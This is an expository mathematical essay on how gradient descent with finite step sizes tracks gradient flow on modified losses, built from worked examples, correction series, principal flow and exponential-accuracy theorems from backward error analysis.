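# Can the best-predicting function be the objective of training? Modified losses for gradient descent with finite steps

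## What does it mean to say that training follows a function other than its stated loss?

Almost all neural networks learn by some variant of gradient descent. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. A second formula, the loss L, takes in the parameters and returns one number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the simplest case, least squares, in which the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the recorded values and the model's outputs. Programmers write the training code to make L small.

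To lower L one has to know which way is down. With a single parameter x, the derivative L′(x) settles this: where it is positive, L rises to the right, so x should move left. With many parameters the gradient, ∇L, takes the derivative's place. It is the list of the derivatives with respect to each parameter separately, and it points in the direction of steepest rise. Gradient descent repeats one line many times:

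new parameters = old parameters − h × ∇L(old parameters)

The multiplier h is the step size, which practitioners usually call the learning rate. Hanada compares the procedure to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Because the ball stops each time, it never builds up speed, and only the local slope matters. Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of the data instead of all of it.

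A Taylor expansion shows why the rule works. After one step the loss equals L − h‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient, plus terms of order h² and higher. If h is small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible, the loss falls. In practice people often choose an h too large to neglect them.

### Two motions on one parabola

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The parameters x move continuously with velocity −∇L, so dx/dt = −∇L(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it as an idealization of small-step gradient descent. Theorists like gradient flow because they can apply calculus to it directly. For example, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so it can never rise, whatever its shape. In *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, Rosca, Wu and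 colleagues (2023) use this example and note that the matching claim for discrete steps is harder to prove and depends on the form of the loss. They also note that the step size does not appear in the equation, so gradient flow on L cannot explain how the step size affects training.

To compare gradient descent with gradient flow, we need to assign a length of time to each step. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −h∇L, which is how far gradient flow would move them in time h if its velocity stayed constant. We therefore count one step as time h, a convention that *Edge Flow* (2026) also uses for its continuous model of training.

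Take the loss L(x) = x²/2, whose derivative is simply x, and a step size of 0.5. Each step of gradient descent replaces x by x − 0.5x, which halves it. Gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −x, and its solution shrinks x by the factor e^(−t). Over the time 0.5 that corresponds to one step, the factor is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2025), in *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods*, give both formulas for a parabola of any curvature. Starting from x = 1, they yield:

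| Steps taken | Time elapsed | Gradient descent | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00098 | 0.0067 |

The gap arises because gradient flow slows continuously as the slope flattens, while gradient descent uses the slope at the start of each step for the whole step and so goes further. Smaller steps narrow the gap. Over one unit of time, gradient flow takes x from 1 to 0.368, while ten steps of size 0.1 take it to 0.349 and a hundred steps of size 0.01 take it to 0.366.

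Now suppose someone sees only the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, knows that the values are half a unit of time apart, and assumes they come from gradient flow on some function. If that function is a parabola cx²/2, gradient flow multiplies x by e^(−0.5c) every half unit of time. This factor equals one half when c is 2 ln 2, about 1.386, so the person would infer the steeper function 0.693x² rather than x²/2. Gradient flow on 0.693x² reproduces the halving exactly, at every step and from every starting point. Rosca and colleagues give the general formula for quadratic losses, which depends on the step size. For h = 0.1, the required curvature is only 1.054.

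In one dimension, the steeper parabola changes only how fast x approaches zero, since there is just one path to it. With more parameters, the path can change too. If L also had a shallow direction with a curvature of 0.1, matching steps of size 0.5 would require steepening that direction by about 3 percent and the other by 39 percent. This uneven steepening changes the path, which can then lead to a different minimum if the loss has many.

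The search for the steeper function is a simple case of backward error analysis, a term *Rod Flow* (2026) traces to James Wilkinson's work on numerical linear algebra in the 1960s. Backward error analysis looks for a slightly different problem that the computed answer solves exactly, whereas forward error analysis measures how far the computed answer is from the right one, which is 0.107 after one step in the example. For gradient descent, the slightly different problem is a differential equation, called the modified equation, whose solution passes through the discrete steps or very near them. Mathematicians write this equation as a series in powers of h. If the series, cut off at some order, describes gradient flow on a function, that function is a modified loss. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied the method to neural network training and derived a modified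 loss whose first correction adds a multiple of the squared length of the gradient to L.

### From a better fit to talk of objectives

Barrett and Dherin's result is that the steps of gradient descent lie closer to gradient flow on the modified loss than to gradient flow on L. Researchers often put it more strongly. In *Implicit Regularisation in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) write that gradient descent "can thus be seen as implicitly minimising the modified loss". In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn from graphs, such as webs of linked products, by training on randomly sampled pieces of the graph. They ask "what objective is actually optimized?" and answer that stochastic gradient descent implicitly minimizes the loss on the sampled pieces plus a penalty on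 how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. They even conclude that different ways of sampling the graph solve different learning problems.

The researchers trained on random pieces of a benchmark of products, with one update per piece, and reached a test accuracy of 77.7 percent. When they pooled the gradients of all the pieces into a single update, which removes the variance penalty from the modified loss, accuracy fell to 70.9 percent. The drop fits the theory, but pooling also means fewer updates per pass through the data, which could explain part of it. A difference in accuracy also doesn't test whether the modified loss predicts the path of the parameters.

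*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner reason to take the stronger wording seriously. In its smallest experiment, the model multiplies its input by two numbers in succession, and the target output is the input plus noise. Any two numbers whose product is 1 minimize the loss, so the minima form a hyperbola. Gradient flow on the loss would stop wherever it reached this curve. Stochastic gradient descent reached the curve quickly, then drifted slowly along it until both numbers were 1 or both were −1. The loss is constant along the curve, so it doesn't explain the drift. Arditi and colleagues add to the loss a term proportional to the average squared length of the batch gradient, and on the curve that term is smallest at exactly the two points where the runs settled. They call the sum an effective objective, but say they have not proved that training converges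 to its minima. The drift in this case needs noisy batches as well as finite steps, since the gradient over all the data is zero everywhere on the curve.

One could describe the same facts without giving training a new objective. In *SGD's Bias* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth derived an extra drift that sampling noise adds to stochastic gradient descent. The post treats descent on the stated loss as the "intended" drift and the extra drift as a bias. In a comment on the post, Jonathan Uesato pointed to the alternative description, in which the discretized process optimizes a modified objective. Both descriptions are consistent with the mathematics. To treat the second as a claim that can be true or false, and not just a manner of speaking, one needs a test for it.

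### The predictive criterion

Under the predictive criterion, the objective of a training process is whichever function best predicts the path of its parameters. Some philosophers similarly attribute goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. The criterion is appealing here because it turns the loose idea of training "following" a function into something one can compute. The stated loss counts as the objective only if it predicts the path better than other functions do.

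The phrase "best-predicting function" defines an objective only once we choose a law of motion, a measure of error and a class of permitted functions. Let x₀, x₁, …, x_N be the parameters that training actually produces. A law of motion is a rule that turns a candidate function F and a starting point into a sequence of predicted parameters. A measure of error turns the actual and predicted sequences into a single number. The objective is then the function F in the permitted class for which this number is smallest.

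Which function training follows depends most on the law of motion we choose. In the halving example, 0.693x² predicts best if the law is gradient flow. But gradient descent with step size 0.5 is an equally valid choice, and under that law x²/2, the loss in the code, predicts every step exactly. The claim that training follows some other function therefore depends on first choosing gradient flow.

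Whether a function fits also depends on which runs it has to predict. A single run from x = 1 never visits a negative number, so a candidate could take any shape to the left of zero and fit that run just as well. It is much harder for one function to predict the runs from all starting points. The parabola 0.693x² does, but a real network's loss is not guaranteed to have a corresponding function that does.

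The number of steps over which training must follow the function is also open. Barrett and Dherin's theorem bounds the error after one step. Rosca and colleagues also build their flows to match one step, then use them over several. Actual training is much longer (Arditi and colleagues ran some of their experiments for two million steps), and a small error per step may accumulate or die away over that time.

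Whether prediction error accumulates can depend on how it is measured. On x²/2, starting from x = 1 with step size 0.5, gradient flow differs from gradient descent by 0.107 after one step and by less than 0.006 after ten. Over the same steps, its prediction goes from 1.2 times the true value to 6.9 times, so the absolute error shrinks while the relative error grows. A function can also predict something other than the path. Arditi and colleagues used their effective objective to predict where training ends up. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argued that stochastic gradient descent minimizes an average of "a different loss than the one used to compute the gradients", and this loss describes how the parameters spread out in the long run. In their analysis the parameters also circulate in closed loops without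 lowering that loss, so a function can describe well where the parameters spend their time and still predict poorly where they go next.

Finally, we have to specify the class of permitted functions. Adding a constant to F doesn't change its gradient, so the criterion can at best identify F up to a constant. We have to decide how smooth F must be, how complicated it may be, and whether its formula may contain the step size. Modified losses do contain the step size, so by this criterion, lowering the learning rate halfway through a run would change the training objective.

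Backward error analysis adds one candidate to the class for each point at which its series in powers of the step size h might stop. Whether keeping more terms always gives a better candidate depends on the kind of series. A series converges at a given h if adding terms brings the total as close as one likes to a single value. A series is asymptotic to a quantity if, as h goes to zero, the error from any fixed number of terms shrinks faster than the last power of h kept. A series can be asymptotic without converging, and Rosca and colleagues report that this is usually true of the full series for gradient descent. The first few corrections then improve the prediction when h is small, but at the step size used in practice, the later terms may eventually grow without limit.

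## How are the corrections to the loss worked out, order by order?

We begin by writing down the form of the modified equation, leaving its terms unknown:

dx/dt = −∇L(x) + h f₁(x) + h² f₂(x) + …

Each f assigns a velocity to every point x and doesn't depend on h. We choose the f's so that a solution starting at the current parameters arrives, after time h, exactly where one step of gradient descent lands. We expand the solution in powers of h and compare it with the step, x − h∇L. The step contains no power of h above the first, so all the higher powers in the expansion have to cancel. Cancelling h² fixes f₁, cancelling h³ fixes f₂, and so on.

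### The first correction

After time h, the solution has moved from x to x + h × (velocity) + (h²/2) × (acceleration), plus terms of order h³. The velocity at the start is −∇L + h f₁, up to order h². The velocity depends only on position, so by the chain rule the acceleration is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity, multiplied by the velocity itself. To lowest order the velocity is −∇L, and its matrix of derivatives is −H, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The acceleration is therefore (−H)(−∇L) = H∇L, and

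x(h) = x − h∇L + h² (f₁ + ½H∇L) + terms of order h³.

The bracket has to vanish, so f₁ = −½H∇L.

This correction happens to be minus the gradient of a function. The squared length ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries, and differentiating it gives 2H∇L. So f₁ is minus the gradient of ¼‖∇L‖², and the equation with one correction is gradient flow on

L + (h/4)‖∇L‖².

This is the first modified loss, which Barrett and Dherin derived in the same way. The added term penalizes steep places, and the penalty grows with the step size. The term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so if L has global minima, the modified loss has the same ones, but the paths towards them can differ.

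Barrett and Dherin prove that one step of gradient descent differs from gradient flow on L by an error of order h², and from gradient flow on the modified loss by an error of order h³. For the parabola x²/2, the modified loss adds a penalty of hx²/4, which raises the curvature from 1 to 1.25 at h = 0.5. Starting from x = 1, the error after one step is 0.107 for the flow on L and 0.035 for the flow on the modified loss. At h = 0.25 the errors are 0.029 and 0.005, so halving the step size cuts the first by a factor of nearly four and the second by about seven.

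*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) explains the ½ in f₁ by counting. It approximates the smooth motion over time h with n steps of length h/n. The second step uses a slope that one earlier step has changed, the third uses a slope that two earlier steps have changed, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 changes, each contributing (h/n)² H∇L to the final position. As n grows, the total approaches (h²/2)H∇L. One full step of gradient descent uses a single slope and has no such contribution, so f₁ has to cancel it.

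Smith and colleagues applied the same counting to stochastic gradient descent, over one pass through the data in m batches. Each batch gradient is evaluated at the point reached after the earlier batches, so the endpoint depends on their order. Averaged over all orders, the endpoint agrees, up to terms of order (mh)³, with gradient flow on the modified loss L plus h/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. Arditi and colleagues added this kind of term to explain the drift along their hyperbola. The added term equals (h/4)‖∇L‖² plus h/4 times the variance of the batch gradients, and the second part is the variance penalty that Wang and colleagues studied. The result holds for the average over orders, not for any single run. It also requires mh to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation, because one pass usually contains many batches.

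### An older problem in numerical analysis

The derivation does not use L until the squared gradient appears, so the steps before that apply to any equation dx/dt = f(x). Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for such an equation, steps from x to x + h f(x). Its first correction is −½f′f, where f′ is the matrix of derivatives of f. Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to gradient flow, so numerical analysts had worked out its corrections long before anyone used them to study neural networks.

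Backward error analysis came from Wilkinson's work on linear algebra, but according to Hairer, Wanner and Lubich (2002), in *Backward Error Analysis and Structure Preservation*, people took much longer to see its use for differential equations. Warming and Hyett (1974), in *The modified equation approach to the stability and accuracy analysis*, applied it to finite-difference methods, which approximate derivatives by differences between nearby values. In the 1990s several groups found formulas for the corrections at every order. They mainly wanted to know whether a very long simulation, such as one of planetary orbits, keeps the right overall behaviour even after the computed positions have drifted from the true ones.

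Smith and colleagues cite a 2017 machine-learning paper by Li, Tai and E that derived a modified equation for stochastic gradient descent that includes random noise. Barrett and Dherin's paper on plain gradient descent followed in 2020. *Rod Flow* still uses the first correction in a 2026 model of training in which the parameters oscillate.

### The general recursion

*Backward error analysis for numerical integrators* (Reich, 1996) gives a recursion for the corrections. It takes the equation with the corrections found so far, runs it for the time of one step, and compares its endpoint with where the step actually lands. The leading part of the mismatch is the next correction.

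In symbols, suppose we already have f₁ to fₙ₋₁. Let φₙ₋₁(h, x) be the point that the equation with those corrections reaches after time h, starting from x. For gradient descent, the next correction is

fₙ(x) = limit as h → 0 of [x − h∇L(x) − φₙ₋₁(h, x)] / hⁿ⁺¹.

Adding hⁿfₙ to the velocity for a time h moves the endpoint by hⁿ⁺¹fₙ, to leading order. This removes the mismatch at order hⁿ⁺¹ without changing the lower orders, so we never have to revise an earlier correction. Hairer and Lubich (2000), in *Asymptotic expansions and backward analysis for numerical integrators*, note that the procedure determines every term uniquely, and they print a fifteen-line program that finds the terms for an equation in one variable. The uniqueness applies to equations written as a series in powers of h, so some other kind of equation might also fit the steps.

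*Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) writes out the recursion for gradient descent at all orders. It concludes that the nth correction contains derivatives of the loss up to order n + 1, so the computation needed grows quickly with n for a network with many parameters, and that the first correction we leave out gives the leading part of the error each step adds. For the parabola at h = 0.5, this estimate of the first step's error is 0.125 with no corrections and 0.042 with one. The true errors are 0.107 and 0.035.

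### The second correction

To find f₂ we carry the expansion to order h³. The lecture notes *Backward Error Analysis* do this for Euler's method in general. With f short for −∇L, the condition is

f₂ + ½(f′f₁ + f₁′f) + ⅙ × (third time derivative of x along gradient flow) = 0.

The middle term is there because f₁ changes the acceleration, and the last one comes directly from the Taylor expansion. For gradient descent the pieces are:

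- f′f₁ = ½H²∇L
- f₁′f = ½H²∇L + ½∇³L[∇L, ∇L]
- third time derivative = −H²∇L − ∇³L[∇L, ∇L]

Here H²∇L is the gradient multiplied by the Hessian twice, and ∇³L is the three-index array of all third derivatives of L. Putting the gradient into two of the three slots of ∇³L gives a vector with one entry per parameter. Its ith entry is the sum, over all j and k, of ∂³L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ∂xₖ times the jth and kth entries of the gradient. This entry measures how the curvature along the current gradient direction would change if parameter i moved.

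Collecting terms, the coefficient of H²∇L is ½ − ⅙ = ⅓ and that of the third-derivative term is ¼ − ⅙ = 1/12. So

f₂ = −(⅓H²∇L + 1/12 ∇³L[∇L, ∇L]),

which agrees with the result of Rosca and colleagues. The derivation doesn't require f₂ to be minus the gradient of a function, as f₁ was, and whether it is one has to be checked separately.

A parabola has no third derivative, so to see both parts of f₂ at work we need another example. The lecture notes and Hairer and Lubich both use the equation dx/dt = x², which is gradient flow on L = −x³/3. This loss has no minimum, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The equation with its first three corrections is

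dx/dt = x² − hx³ + (3/2)h²x⁴ − (8/3)h³x⁵.

The coefficient 3/2 is the sum of 4/3 from the Hessian part of f₂ and 1/6 from the third-derivative part. From x = 1 with h = 0.1, one step of gradient descent reaches 1.1. Over the same time, gradient flow reaches 1.1111, the equation with one correction reaches 1.0983, and the equation with two corrections reaches 1.1003.

Over longer times, the corrections can also change whether the solution stays finite. Starting from 1, the solution of dx/dt = x² becomes infinite at time 1, but gradient descent gives a finite value after every step. The notes *Backward Error Analysis* point out that the equation with one correction also has a solution for all time, since its velocity, x² − hx³, falls to zero at x = 1/h. However, this solution levels off at 1/h, while the values from gradient descent keep growing. Hairer and Lubich found that, at h = 0.02, the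 truncated equations followed the steps closely even beyond time 1.

### Summing the whole series for a quadratic loss

If L is quadratic, the Hessian is the same everywhere and all the higher derivatives are zero. Only the terms with repeated factors of H survive, and Rosca and colleagues prove that the nth one is

fₙ = −Hⁿ∇L/(n + 1).

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions along which a quadratic loss curves independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature in its direction. Along an eigenvector, multiplying by H is just multiplying by λ. The corrected equation is then gradient flow on a parabola with curvature

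λ + hλ²/2 + h²λ³/3 + h³λ⁴/4 + … = −ln(1 − hλ)/h.

As in the halving example, we can also find this curvature c without the series, by setting e^(−ch) equal to 1 − hλ. Hairer and Lubich give the corresponding logarithm for other numerical methods applied to linear equations, and they call the series' convergence in this case exceptional.

For λ = 1, h = 0.5 and a start at x = 1, the successive sums are:

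| Corrections included | Curvature | x after one step | x after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.607 | 0.0067 |
| One | 1.25 | 0.535 | 0.0019 |
| Two | 1.333 | 0.513 | 0.0013 |
| Three | 1.365 | 0.505 | 0.0011 |
| All | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

The last row is the parabola 0.693x² from the halving example. With several directions, the formula applies to each one separately, which is why the loss steepens unevenly.

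For positive curvature, the series converges only when hλ is below 1. At hλ = 1, the sum is infinite. Gradient descent then reaches the minimum in a single step, which gradient flow on a parabola can't do in finite time. When hλ is above 1, the terms eventually grow without limit.

Gradient descent still converges when hλ is between 1 and 2, although each step jumps across the minimum. With λ = 1 and h = 1.5, for example, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. The jumps grow only when hλ exceeds 2. But every term in the series for the curvature is positive, so wherever we truncate it, the corrected equation predicts a smooth approach to the minimum from one side, even when the real steps diverge. Rosca and colleagues show that every truncation fails in this way for quadratic losses with a minimum.

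### The principal flow

Rosca and colleagues get past this limit by using the logarithm even where the series that led to it diverges. For a general loss, they keep only the terms built from the gradient and the Hessian and drop everything with a third or higher derivative. The terms they keep have the same coefficients as in the quadratic case, so the same logarithm sums them. They call the resulting equation the principal flow:

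dx/dt = Σᵢ [ln(1 − hλᵢ)/(hλᵢ)] (∇L · uᵢ) uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the ith unit eigenvector of the Hessian at the current point, λᵢ is its eigenvalue, and ∇L · uᵢ is the component of the gradient in that direction. If hλᵢ is close to zero, the factor in square brackets is close to −1 and the motion in that direction is ordinary gradient flow. As hλᵢ rises towards 1, the factor becomes more negative and the motion speeds up.

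Once hλᵢ exceeds 1, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. It has no real value, but it has a complex one: ln(1 − hλ) = ln(hλ − 1) + iπ, where i is the square root of −1. In the example with λ = 1 and h = 1.5, the solution starting from 1 is

x(t) = 0.5^(t/h) × [cos(πt/h) + i sin(πt/h)].

At the end of each step, t/h is a whole number, so the sine is zero and x takes the same real values as in gradient descent: −0.5, 0.25 and so on. In the middle of the first step, x is 0.707i. The solution has to go around the minimum through the complex plane, because gradient flow on a smooth real function can't cross a minimum. To get from 1 to −0.5 along the real line, it would have to pass through zero, where its velocity is zero.

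The real part of the logarithm, ln(hλ − 1), also gives the right threshold for instability. It is negative when hλ is between 1 and 2, so the oscillations shrink, and positive when hλ is above 2, so they grow. On quadratic losses, the principal flow therefore matches gradient descent exactly at every step, even when training diverges.

The tradeoff is that the flow may no longer come from a loss. Rosca and colleagues note that the principal flow isn't always the gradient flow of a real-valued function. It can't be one when it is complex-valued, so it can predict the parameters well without supplying a function that could be the objective under the predictive criterion.

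On losses that aren't quadratic, the principal flow is also only approximate. It contains all of f₁ but lacks the third-derivative part of f₂, so its error after one step is generally of order h³, the same order as for the first modified loss. The error can be small, as on the cubic loss above, where with x = 1 and h = 0.1 the principal flow reaches 1.0998 and gradient descent reaches 1.1. It can be harder to control when hλ is above 1, because on a general loss the solution need not return to real values at the end of each step. Rosca and colleagues warn that the imaginary part can then build up over many steps, and they recommend the flow mainly for describing a few steps at a time.

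## Why do the corrections not add up to an exact answer, and how close can they come?

For most losses, the corrections shrink for a while and then grow without limit, however small the step size, so adding more of them eventually makes the prediction worse. A parabola with hλ below 1 is an exception, because its corrections add up to an exact modified loss.

Mathematicians long used such series without agreeing on whether they should. Hairer and Lubich (2000) quote Gauss, who in 1799 wanted a rigorous proof of why these series come close to the true value if one doesn't take too many terms, and how far one can trust them. They also quote Abel, who in 1826 called divergent series "an invention of the devil". Theorems from the 1980s and 1990s answer Gauss's question for the steps of gradient descent.

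### A loss that produces the harmonic numbers

The divergence is easiest to see on a loss for which we also know an exact answer. Take two parameters, t and y, a small positive constant ε, and

L(t, y) = −t − εy/t.

This loss has no minimum, so nobody would train on it, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Its derivative is −1 + εy/t² with respect to t and −ε/t with respect to y. One step of gradient descent therefore adds h(1 − εy/t²) to t and hε/t to y. If y starts at 0 it stays of order ε, which makes εy/t² of order ε². We ignore everything of order ε² and are left with

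t → t + h and y → y + hε/t.

The parameter t works as a clock, and y adds up the values of ε/t. If h = 1 and t starts at 1, y goes from 0 to ε, then to ε(1 + 1/2), then to ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/3). After n steps, y is ε times the nth harmonic number.

Gradient flow on L moves t at speed 1 and y at speed ε/t, so y = ε ln t. After three steps, gradient descent has reached y = 1.833ε, while gradient flow has reached only 1.386ε.

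To close this gap, we look for a modified loss of the form −t − εy·b(t). Its gradient flow moves y at speed εb(t), so it reproduces the steps if the area under b between t and t + 1 equals 1/t. Backward error analysis gives

b(t) = 1/t + 1/(2t²) + 1/(6t³) − 1/(30t⁵) + 1/(42t⁷) − …

For a general step size h, the term in 1/tⁿ⁺¹ is also multiplied by hⁿ. The second term agrees with the first modified loss, L + (h/4)‖∇L‖². Here ‖∇L‖² is 1 − 2εy/t² up to order ε², so with h = 1 the correction adds −εy/(2t²) to the loss, plus a constant that doesn't affect the gradient.

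The coefficients come from the Euler–Maclaurin formula, which relates sums to integrals. Fornberg (2020) writes it as an expansion of the error of the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve from evenly spaced heights. Hairer and Lubich (1997), in *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators*, use the formula to show that a modified equation can diverge even when the speed depends only on time. They apply the trapezoidal rule to dy/dt = f(t), and the resulting series generally has no sum.

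An exact b does exist in the harmonic example. It is

b(t) = 1/t² + 1/(t+1)² + 1/(t+2)² + …,

which mathematicians call the trigamma function. The area under 1/(t+k)² between t and t + 1 is 1/(t+k) − 1/(t+k+1). When we add these areas for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, everything cancels except 1/t, as required. At t = 1 the function equals 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that Euler found in 1735 to be π²/6, or about 1.645, as Vermeeren (2018) recounts in *Modified equations and π²/6*. Other exact choices of b exist, since one can add any wave that repeats with each step and averages to zero, but the trigamma function is the only one that decreases steadily.

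The table compares the partial sums of the series at t = 1 with this value. Its last column shows how far each truncated equation moves y over the first step, for which the correct value is 1.

| Highest power of h kept | Last term added | b(1) | Distance from π²/6 | y after one step, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 0.6931 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.145 | 0.9431 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1.667 | 0.022 | 1.0056 |
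| 4 | −1/30 | 1.633 | 0.012 | 0.9978 |
| 6 | 1/42 | 1.657 | 0.012 | 1.0017 |
| 8 | −1/30 | 1.624 | 0.021 | 0.9976 |
| 10 | 5/66 | 1.700 | 0.055 | 1.0052 |
| 12 | −691/2730 | 1.446 | 0.198 | 0.9841 |
| 14 | 7/6 | 2.613 | 0.968 | 1.0674 |

Odd powers of h above the first have coefficient zero. The fit improves up to the fourth or sixth power and then gets worse. Summed through the twentieth power, the series gives b(1) as about −479.

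So the series can diverge even when an exact modified loss exists. The harmonic example is favourable because it has such a loss. Gelfreich and Vieiro (2026) note in *Discrete averaging for discrete time dynamical systems* that for a general rule that moves every point a little, no flow passes exactly through the steps.

### Where to stop

The best place to stop adding terms is near the smallest one, and stopping there is called optimal truncation. The smallest term in the table is 1/42. Stopping just before or just after it leaves an error in b(1) of 0.012, about half the size of the term.

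Reducing the step size moves the smallest term to a higher power of h and makes it much smaller. With h = 0.5, the smallest term at t = 1 comes at the twelfth power and is about 6×10⁻⁵. The exact value of b(1) is 1.28987, and stopping at the smallest term misses it by 3×10⁻⁵. Halving the step size has cut the best attainable error by a factor of nearly 400. With a single correction at both step sizes, the error would have fallen by a factor of less than four. With h = 0.1, the smallest term comes at the 62nd power and is about 2×10⁻²⁶.

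The best stopping point also depends on where the parameters are. Apart from an overall factor, the terms depend only on the ratio h/t. With h = 1, the smallest term is therefore at the sixth power when t = 1 and at the twelfth when t = 2. This complicates the predictive criterion, because the most accurate truncation changes during training. A single function has to use the same number of terms across the whole region, so it keeps too many in some places or too few in others.

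For a real loss we don't know the exact answer, so we have to find the stopping point from the terms themselves. Gelfreich and Vieiro show how to do this numerically with the Hénon map, a two-variable rule that mathematicians often use as a test case. At each point of a grid, they computed approximations of increasing order and looked for the order at which two successive approximations differed least. Across a large region, the approximations kept improving up to the tenth, the highest they tried, and in its middle the error was below the computer's precision. Elsewhere the approximations got worse from the start, which they take to mean that no flow describes the steps well there. The boundary between the good and bad regions was fairly sharp.

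### Why the terms grow

In the harmonic example, the coefficient of hⁿ in b(t) is the nth derivative of 1/t times a number that depends only on n. The number shrinks quickly, roughly like 2/(2π)ⁿ for even n. The derivative grows faster, because differentiating 1/t n times gives n!/tⁿ⁺¹, up to a sign. The size of the nth term is therefore about

(2/t) × n! × (h/2πt)ⁿ.

Raising n by one multiplies this by nh/(2πt), so the terms shrink while n is below 2πt/h and grow afterwards. A smaller h delays the growth but can't prevent it, because n eventually exceeds 2πt/h however small h is. The smallest term is near n = 2πt/h. There, n! is close to (n/e)ⁿ, apart from a slowly changing factor, so the smallest term is roughly proportional to e^(−2πt/h).

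The factorial appears because 1/t is infinite at t = 0. A function's Taylor series around a point converges only as far as the nearest singularity, such as a point where the function becomes infinite. If the singularity is a distance R away, the nth derivative keeps reaching sizes of about n!/Rⁿ as n grows. The singularity can be at a complex number. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth on the whole real line but infinite at x = i and x = −i, so its derivatives at x = 0 grow factorially. A quadratic loss doesn't have this growth because all its derivatives beyond the second are zero.

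A correction for a general loss is a sum of products of derivatives, and the number of products grows with the order. Hairer and Lubich bound the whole sum. They suppose that the velocity, which is −∇L for gradient descent, is at most M in size within a distance R of the current point, including complex values of the parameters. A standard inequality due to Cauchy then limits its kth derivative to k!M/Rᵏ. From this they show that the nth term of the series moves the parameters over one step by at most a constant times

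(Chn)ⁿ,

where C is proportional to M/R. This bound is smallest when Chn = 1/e, that is, when n is about 1/(eCh). At that point it equals e⁻ⁿ, or e^(−1/(eCh)). The best number of terms is therefore proportional to 1/h, and the smallest term is exponentially small in 1/h.

### The theorems on exponential accuracy

Neishtadt proved the first general result of this kind in 1984. It concerns families of maps, where a map takes each point to a new point, as one step of gradient descent does. If the map is analytic (a convergent Taylor series describes it near every point) and moves points only slightly, then some flow matches it up to an exponentially small error. Neishtadt's proof rewrites the map as a flow with a rapid oscillation and then averages the oscillation away, which doesn't give a usable formula for the resulting flow. In 1994, Benettin and Giorgilli applied the result to numerical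 integration methods for simulating mechanical systems. Hairer and Lubich proved it for a broad class of methods that includes Euler's, and Reich gave another proof based on the recursion for the corrections.

For gradient descent, all these results take the same form. If L is analytic and h is small enough, one can truncate the modified equation so that its solution misses the end of a step by at most a constant times

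e^(−c/h).

Halving h squares this exponential, so a factor of 10⁻³ becomes 10⁻⁶ after one halving and 10⁻¹² after two. The constant c is larger when the singularities are far away and the gradient is small. The theorem doesn't imply that the error falls to zero at any fixed step size, and truncating a divergent series can't bring it to zero.

To say anything about a particular step size, one needs actual constants. Gelfreich and Vieiro (2024), in *On exponentially accurate approximation of a near the identity map by an autonomous flow*, supply them. They consider a region of parameter space and everything within a distance δ of it, including complex values. Let s (their ε) be the furthest that one step moves any single parameter from any point in this enlarged region. For gradient descent, s is h times the largest entry of the gradient there. If s/δ is at most 1/(6e), or about 0.061, then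 some flow lands within

3s × exp(−δ/(6es))

of the end of every step that starts in the region. They also prove that a flow with no corrections lands within 2s²/δ.

| s/δ | Bound with no corrections | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.061 | 0.12s | 1.1s |
| 0.01 | 0.02s | 0.0065s |
| 0.001 | 0.002s | 7×10⁻²⁷s |

The exponential bound is useless at the largest allowed ratio, because it permits an error larger than the step. At a ratio of 0.01, it is only three times tighter than the uncorrected bound. At 0.001, the error it permits is far below the precision of any training run. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers at roughly one part in ten million, so nobody could detect an error this small in the recorded parameters.

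Gelfreich and Vieiro don't get their flow by truncating the series. They build its velocity from the steps themselves. Starting from a point x₀, they follow the map to x₁, x₂ and so on, and form the differences Δ₁ = x₁ − x₀, Δ₂ = x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀, and so on. The velocity, measured per step, is

Δ₁ − Δ₂/2 + Δ₃/3 − …,

cut off after m differences. It agrees with the series up to order m and generally differs from it after that. At s/δ = 0.01 the exponential bound uses seven differences, and at 0.001 it uses 62. For the parabola x²/2 with h = 0.5, one, two and three differences give curvatures of 1, 1.25 and 1.333, the same values as the series. The method needs no derivatives of the loss beyond the gradient, which could make it practical for a network.

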